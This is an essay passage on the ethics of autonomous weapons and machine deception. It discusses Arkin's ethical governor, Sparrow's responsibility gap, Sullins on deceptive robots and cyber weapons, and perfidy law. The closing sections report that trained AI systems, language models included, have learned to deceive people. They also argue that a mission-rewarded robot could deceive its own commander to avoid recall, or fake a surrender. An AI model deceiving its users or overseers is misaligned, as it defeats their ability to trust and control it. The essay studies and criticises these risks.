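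The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the governor tries the most effective weapon first and moves to a weaker one only if the first fails the test. In the researchers' invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If each shot is independent, four Hellfires would have a 59% chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). A human commander might well accept those odds against a minor target to avoid killing a taxi driver, but the governor never compares four Hellfires with the bomb. Engineers could fix this easily, but they would still have to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a convoy, and the governor only looks up their decision in a table.

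Perception is the harder problem, and the simulation did not test it, because the drone was given the identity of the enemy's vehicles. Arkin lists reliably telling combatants from noncombatants among the remaining "daunting problems", and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, on Opinion Global, he calls the work "baby steps" and says it is nowhere near a system that anyone could field.

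Sparrow thinks the whole approach is unworkable. He told Dabringer that an enemy tank is normally a lawful target, but that it may have surrendered or just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren. He doubts that robots will recognise such circumstances in the foreseeable future, and adds that no philosopher has ever found a formula for what is ethical. His doubt about recognition is the stronger objection, because the governor only has to follow the laws of war on a particular mission, which doesn't require a formula for all of ethics. In a later defence of the idea, Arkin limits autonomous weapons to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. Clearing rooms is an odd choice, since a room may well contain a family. Sparrow accepts that an autonomous weapon might discriminate well enough in a few roles, such as returning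 fire at an enemy's guns, so he and Arkin disagree less than they appear to.

### Sullins's answer and Tonkens's objections

In "RoboWarfare", Sullins compares research on soldiers' conduct with the claim that robots could behave better. He also considers philosophical criticisms of the claim and how robots already in use were affecting just warfare. In the Dabringer interview from the same year, he said the top priority should be to turn ethical governors from an idea into a working part of new weapons.

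He said the main obstacle was commercial. A weapon with a working governor would, in theory, refuse orders that it judged unethical, and this was "proving to be a difficult technology to sell". Some of this reluctance is hard to defend, because soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. But a commander could reasonably fear that the machine will misread the scene and refuse a lawful shot while her troops are under fire. Arkin's design allows operators to override individual rules, which would make it easier to sell but less useful against the commanders who most need to be restrained.

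Sullins supports governors, but he wouldn't let a robot with one fight alone. One of his five conditions for armed telerobots is that every aspect of the decision to fire must pass through a moral agent, and he says an abort button isn't enough. An artificial moral agent in his sense would meet this condition, but he thought those were a long way off. Until they exist, the condition rules out using a machine as a weapon if a human can't stay involved in the decision to fire.

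A governor on its own fails this condition, since it is essentially a sophisticated abort button. It works well as a second check on a weapon that a human controls. The operator would decide whether to fire, and the governor could block the shot. This would give an army many of the benefits Arkin wants, including a weapon that can wait before firing, without leaving the decision to a machine. The weapon would be slower than a fully autonomous one.

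Sullins thought this speed would eventually lead commanders to automate firing, so he expected armies to drop his condition under pressure. The condition may still be right, but an army is unlikely to keep to it on its own if its enemies don't.

Sullins was more hopeful about the distant future. He told Dabringer that people make moral decisions largely from emotion, so building an artificial moral agent would force engineers to make something that can justify its actions more rationally. He thought such machines might teach people to be more ethical. But he said engineers shouldn't try to build them unless they can make them fully capable moral agents.

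The philosopher Ryan Tonkens agrees with Arkin that if armies build these weapons, they should program them to behave ethically. But he doubts anyone has shown that the machines could behave more ethically than humans. He also points out that human soldiers would still fight alongside the robots and commit crimes, especially when automated warfare presents them with complicated new moral problems. Even if robots did behave better in some situations, a war with robots might not be more ethical overall, and there might be better ways to stop soldiers from committing crimes.

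This last objection is the most damaging. Arkin argues well that the present level of civilian deaths is unacceptable, but that is a reason to try every promising remedy, including the training in Iraq, which already has some evidence behind it. Even his idea that robots could report abuses doesn't require an autonomous weapon, since an unarmed robot with a camera could do it.

### The responsibility gap

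Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raises a different objection, which would apply even if the robots usually behaved well. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be charged for what the aircraft did. He concludes that such weapons are unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, and killing people without that responsibility treats them like vermin.

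Sparrow considers three candidates for who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they can't predict what a machine that learns from experience will do. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, she didn't control the decision she is being blamed for. The machine can't be responsible unless it can be punished, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires the ability to suffer. If engineers built a robot that could suffer in the right way, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

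Sparrow compares these robots to child soldiers, who make their own choices but aren't mature enough to be fully responsible for them. By "autonomous" he means machines that act for reasons of their own and revise their beliefs, not just weapons that pick their own targets. He told Dabringer that no existing military robot came anywhere near this. A simpler automatic weapon should be compared to a landmine, for which people such as those who laid it or ordered it are responsible.

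Sullins replied in his 2014 chapter on deception that nobody should worry deeply about the gap. He wrote that it would be unrealistic to excuse a weapon's owners and operators from responsibility because the weapon is autonomous. He cited "The Rules", a set of principles for computing. Under the first, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects.

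The word "foreseeable" weakens this reply, because Sparrow's argument is about acts that nobody could foresee. Sullins was earlier closer to Sparrow's position, when he compared the programmers of an autonomous robot to the parents of a grown child. Sparrow uses almost the same comparison to argue that the programmers are not responsible.

Sullins could say that the general risk is foreseeable even if the particular act isn't, since anyone who deploys a weapon that learns knows it may do something terrible that nobody predicted. *Just War and Robots' Killings* defends a view like this by using Sparrow's own analogy against him. A warlord who arms children and sends them to fight is plainly responsible for the people they kill, because it is negligent to give weapons to those who lack the competence to use them. The same is true of a general who deploys an incompetent robot.

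That covers reckless deployment, but a careful army might test its robots thoroughly and meet a demanding safety standard, and one of them might still commit an atrocity. The same article accepts that there may then be nobody to blame, even though the people who deployed the weapon remain responsible. It calls this a "blameworthiness gap" and argues that it is tolerable, since people already accept something similar with bridges and medicines. A bridge may collapse in a flood so rare that building for it would have been wasteful. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because the people who bear the risk of a killer robot usually gain nothing from it.

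Others try to settle in advance who will answer for the robot. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept before the weapon is used. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already offers a solution. Sparrow says that if armies use such weapons, they must hold the commander strictly liable, though he worries that this would be unfair to her. Blank check responsibility partly addresses that worry, because she would have agreed to be held responsible.

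Sullins is right about the weapons that exist or are likely soon, because their designers and users can foresee the main ways they might fail. But he has no answer to the case Sparrow describes. An army can always name someone to answer for a robot's actions, but that doesn't make her guilty of something she could neither predict nor prevent.

### Practice and rules up to 2019

By March 2019, few weapons in service could find and attack targets entirely on their own, according to Klare. The American Phalanx gun could fire by itself at missiles or aircraft attacking a ship, but it couldn't search for targets, and human operators were always there to take over. Israel's Harpy drone, by contrast, could circle over an area for several hours, searching for enemy radars to destroy.

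The Harpy would fail Sullins's condition, since no moral agent decides to attack the particular radar it finds. Whether that matters depends on who is near the radar. The condition is much more convincing for weapons that target people than for Phalanx, which mostly shoots at objects with nobody inside. Requiring a human decision for each incoming missile could get a ship's crew killed.

American policy was looser than Sullins's condition because it didn't require a human decision on every attack. A 2012 Defense Department directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, thought it possible if not likely that the US military would feel compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons in response to what its enemies built.

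Governments were also discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. About two dozen states wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, and a few states with advanced robotics programmes, notably Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, had blocked consideration of the proposal.

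## When a military robot or cyber weapon may deceive

Arkin, who wants robots to obey the laws of war, has also built robots that deceive. Sullins discussed that work in his 2014 chapter on deception in robotic and cyber warfare, both of which he calls "informational warfare". He concludes that a machine may deceive an enemy, and that this is sometimes the more ethical choice.

### When a falsehood does good

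Moral theories differ on whether lying in war is permissible. A strict deontologist, who judges acts by duty and not by their results, would forbid it. A rule utilitarian, who looks for the rules with the best results, might accept a rule allowing people to lie to hostile agents. Sullins doesn't try to settle this. He treats ethics as a kind of tool, an idea he takes partly from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought societies should revise their values when experience shows they no longer work. He also draws on Mario Bunge, who noticed that many moral statements have an if-then form, so engineers could program them. Sullins sees Arkin's ethical governor as an example of this.

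Sullins then argues that a true statement can have a bad effect and a false one a good effect, so he rejects the simple view that truth is good and deceit is bad. Suppose an interrogator asks a local informant whether there are enemy fighters in the area. The informant truthfully answers no, but he knows they will be back soon, and he lets the interrogator go in as if it were safe. Sullins's example of a false statement with a good effect is "my love for you is endless", which is wildly improbable but lovely to hear. Together with helpful truths and harmful lies, these cases make four combinations of truth and effect. An agent who wants good effects must therefore work out how much truth and how much falsehood a situation needs.

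Whether a machine may deceive then depends on what counts as a good effect. Sullins admits that this varies with point of view, since gaining access to your savings account would be good for him but bad for you. For war, he defines an effect as beneficial if it does not strongly contradict just war theory or the international law of war.

This standard is weak because it would allow a pointless lie that broke no rule. Later in the chapter, Sullins says that deception must leave things better than they would otherwise have been, and must at least advance the rules of engagement, the laws of war and the principles of just war. This stricter standard is better because it requires a reason to deceive. Sullins also says that informational warfare must serve only just wars, which seems to mean that an army with an unjust cause may not even use a decoy. This will not restrain many armies, because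 few think their cause is unjust.

Sullins adds a measure of harm he calls informational dissolution, meaning the loss of information. A virus that wipes a computer causes it, and so does a bullet that destroys a brain and its memories. The harder the information is to recover, the worse the act. Destroying the Mona Lisa would be far worse than destroying one of a thousand photocopies of it.

On this measure, deception can do good. If an inflatable tank draws a missile away from a real one, the crew survives and only the decoy is lost. But the measure is crude when applied to people. A soldier's memories are as irretrievable as a child's, but just war theory lets an enemy attack only the soldier. An archive without a backup may also be as hard to replace as either person's memories. The measure works best for comparing attacks on computers, and it can't replace the rules on whom an army may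 target.

### Three virtues for machines

Sullins thinks most human virtues don't fit machines. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and foolhardiness. We admire a brave soldier because she may lose her life protecting others. A robot that drags a wounded soldier out of gunfire does what a brave medic does, but it risks very little, and it has no desires of its own and no sense that it exists. Sullins would consider calling a machine courageous only if it were conscious of its own existence and had a unique personality to lose.

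He takes his machine virtues from computer security instead. Security professionals commonly aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Only authorised people should see stored data, the system should track who changes it, and legitimate users should be able to get it when they need it. Sullins adapts these aims into three virtues:

- *Security.* The system protects sensitive data from intruders and from users with a lower clearance, while keeping it usable for those who need it.
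- *Integrity.* The system stops low-level data from contaminating sensitive data, but it can still use a low-level report, such as an informant's, if someone can verify it.
- *Accessibility.* All users can get the information their clearance entitles them to, at the moment they need it.

Sullins calls these virtues rather than rules because each is a balance between extremes. One extreme is a system that refuses everyone, including a patrol under fire, and the other is a system that answers everyone, including the enemy. But he doesn't explain where the right balance lies, and he defines each virtue partly in terms of the other two. A well-run archive would have all three virtues, and a system directing a massacre could have them too, so the chapter relies on just war theory for nearly all its moral guidance.

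Civilian security systems usually refuse access to protected data but don't lie about doing so. Sullins thinks a weapon this honest would be vulnerable, because it must expect the enemy to deceive it and must sometimes deceive the enemy. He argues that the machine should deceive only when it faces an enemy threat or is trying to defeat an enemy system. With legitimate users, it should lean towards disclosure. A US Army review he cites found that soldiers can trust their robots too little as well as too much. He fears that soldiers could not work with a machine they knew might lie to them.

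### Robots that hide and a referee that lies

The chapter's main technical evidence comes from *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011), which defines deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. The paper's robot deceives when its own outcome depends heavily on what the other party does and the two parties' interests conflict. It then selects a belief to induce in the other party and picks the false signal most likely to produce that belief.

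They tested this with small wheeled robots playing hide-and-seek. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. A robot usually knocked over some markers on its way, so the fallen ones were a clue to where it had gone. Each robot first visited every hiding place ten times to learn the patterns of fallen markers. In the trials, the hider drove towards one place, knocked over markers, and then turned off to hide somewhere else. The seeker looked at the fallen markers and searched a single place.

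The seeker searched the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. That alone is weak evidence that the trick worked, because a seeker choosing at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time and would do at least this badly in about 30% of such experiments. The stronger evidence comes from the 13 trials in which the hider left the right pattern of markers. The seeker went to the wrong place in all 13, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. All five of the hider's failures came in the seven trials where it left the wrong pattern.

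Wagner and Arkin also ran a simulation in which the hider could leave false heat, sounds or tracks, and could ask the seeker about its sensors. The deception succeeded 78% of the time when the hider asked no questions and 95% when it asked three. But the seeker always answered honestly, which an enemy would not do. Each game was a single encounter, so the seeker had no chance to learn to expect deception. The experiments show that one simple machine can mislead another in a game designed for the purpose, but not whether a robot could fool a soldier, or even a second robot that expected a trick.

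Sullins also cites a robot that lied to people. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) had a robot declare who won each round of a game. The robot secretly evened out the wins, because the researchers hoped this would make people play longer and with more interest. When the players found out, some liked the idea and others lost interest, mostly because they thought it unfair. The players were more willing to accept lying by this robot than by robots in general.

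Sullins finds some "hesitant support" for deceptive weapons in this early research. The referee study provides hardly any support, because only a game was at stake and the players were the robot's legitimate users, whom Sullins's own rule is meant to protect from lies.

### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, divides deception in war into permitted ruses and forbidden perfidy, a distinction Sullins doesn't discuss. Ruses mislead an enemy without abusing his respect for the law. Price (2020) quotes the treaty's examples, which are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025)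 lists the treaty's examples, which include faking a surrender, faking a wound, posing as a civilian and misusing United Nations uniforms.

Sullins's test rules out perfidy indirectly, because he doesn't count an effect as beneficial if it strongly contradicts the law of war. But an engineer who relied on the chapter would not learn how to tell perfidy from lawful deception, and the three virtues would not help her do so. The hide-and-seek algorithm doesn't make that distinction either. It picks whichever available signal is most likely to mislead, and for a robot surrounded by soldiers that might be a white flag. To prevent this, someone would have to remove white flags from the robot's list of signals or add a rule to its ethical governor.

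Sullins writes in the chapter that the destruction of a just war can lead to a stronger and lasting peace, which gives him a good reason to care whether soldiers can trust a white flag. If they learn that it may be a trick, they may start shooting people who try to surrender or negotiate, and such a peace becomes much harder to reach.

In cyber warfare, Sullins's standard is in one way stricter than the ban on perfidy. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a cyber operation counts as perfidy under customary law only if someone is killed or injured or, on a broader view, captured. Destroying data or property by the same trick does not count, but Sullins would still treat the lost data as a harm that needs justification. Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, takes a view closer to Sullins's in *Cyber Perfidy* (2013). He argues that the laws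 of war also forbid disguising malicious software as ordinary software that is essential to civilian life.

Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Velenczei argued in 2025 that perfidy requires a victim who believes and trusts, which an autonomous weapon cannot do, so tricking one may not legally qualify. She and two co-authors took a different view in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected and holds fire, and the convoy then launches armed drones that kill people. They argue that Article 37 already forbids this, because the software relied on the signal, in the legally relevant sense, when it held fire.

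The second view is more convincing. Without it, the armies that programmed their weapons most carefully to spare ambulances would be the easiest to attack, and would have a reason to stop programming them that way. The people in the next real ambulance would suffer as a result, even if the trick had fooled only a computer. But the article covers only deception that human designers or operators intend. It leaves out tricks that a weapon discovers by itself, and a machine that chooses its own deceptions, as Sullins imagines, could well discover one.

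### Recognising a legitimate user

Sullins's rule also requires the machine to identify whom it is dealing with. Rowe (2008), in *The ethics of deception in cyberspace*, describes an easy case, the honeypot, which is a computer that exists only to attract attackers so that defenders can study their methods. Only its administrator has an honest reason to use it, so deceiving anyone else does little harm.

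On an ordinary computer, defenders have to guess which users are attackers. Software might flag a user as suspicious and show him false error messages, but honest users also do suspicious things, such as downloading many files at once. Rowe thinks this deception may be unethical if the software is often wrong, although he says a mistake would at most waste time.

In war, a mistake could kill a patrol relying on a false map. Mistakes would be common even with good software, because most users are not intruders. If one session in a thousand belongs to an intruder, and the software catches 99% of intruders but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate users, about ten of every eleven people it deceives will be on its own side. Soldiers in combat may look especially suspicious, since they log in at odd hours, from unfamiliar places and on borrowed equipment. An enemy who has captured a soldier's login will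 look legitimate, so a machine designed to favour disclosure will give him accurate information.

It would be safer for the machine to refuse access when it is unsure, and to lie only to people its operators have positively identified as hostile. Unlike a plausible lie, a refusal shows a soldier that something is wrong, so the soldier can call for help.

Sullins's rule also leaves out civilians, who are neither legitimate users nor enemies. A false report of an attack, meant to draw enemy troops away, could also cause civilians to flee in the wrong direction. Rowe similarly argues that large-scale deception affects many people and will probably hurt some of them.

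### Whether a machine is a better liar

Sullins argues that machines may handle virtuous lies better than people do. The idea of a virtuous lie goes back to Plato's *Republic*. Sullins thinks people judge such lies badly because they easily convince themselves that their own are noble and other people's are wicked. He expects a machine to avoid these conflicts of motive because it has no wants, needs or desires.

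This is right about some lies, such as an officer hiding a botched strike to save his career, because a machine has no career to protect. But its owners do, and they can design it to serve their interests.

A machine can also learn to deceive without having any desires. Wagner and Arkin describe earlier work by Dario Floreano and colleagues, who let robots evolve ways of communicating. When the researchers selected the most successful individuals from genetically dissimilar colonies, the robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. Velenczei reports that by 2025, research had shown that a range of much more capable AI systems already in use, including language models, had also learned from their training to deceive people. This is probably because training rewards a system for getting certain results, and deceiving people sometimes achieves them.

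This is awkward for Sullins because a system that learns in this way may deceive its own users. If a robot scores points for finishing its mission and its commander wants to call it back early, their interests conflict and the robot's outcome depends on her, so both of Wagner and Arkin's conditions for deception hold. Those conditions don't distinguish a commander from an enemy. Designers would have to add a ban on deceiving users that overrides the robot's other goals, and check that the robot had really learned it.

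They could instead limit the weapon to a fixed list of lies that commanders have approved, such as false trails and dummy radio traffic. That would stop it from inventing a fake surrender or a lie to its own side. But commanders would then decide which lies are virtuous, with the self-serving motives that Sullins hoped a machine would lack.
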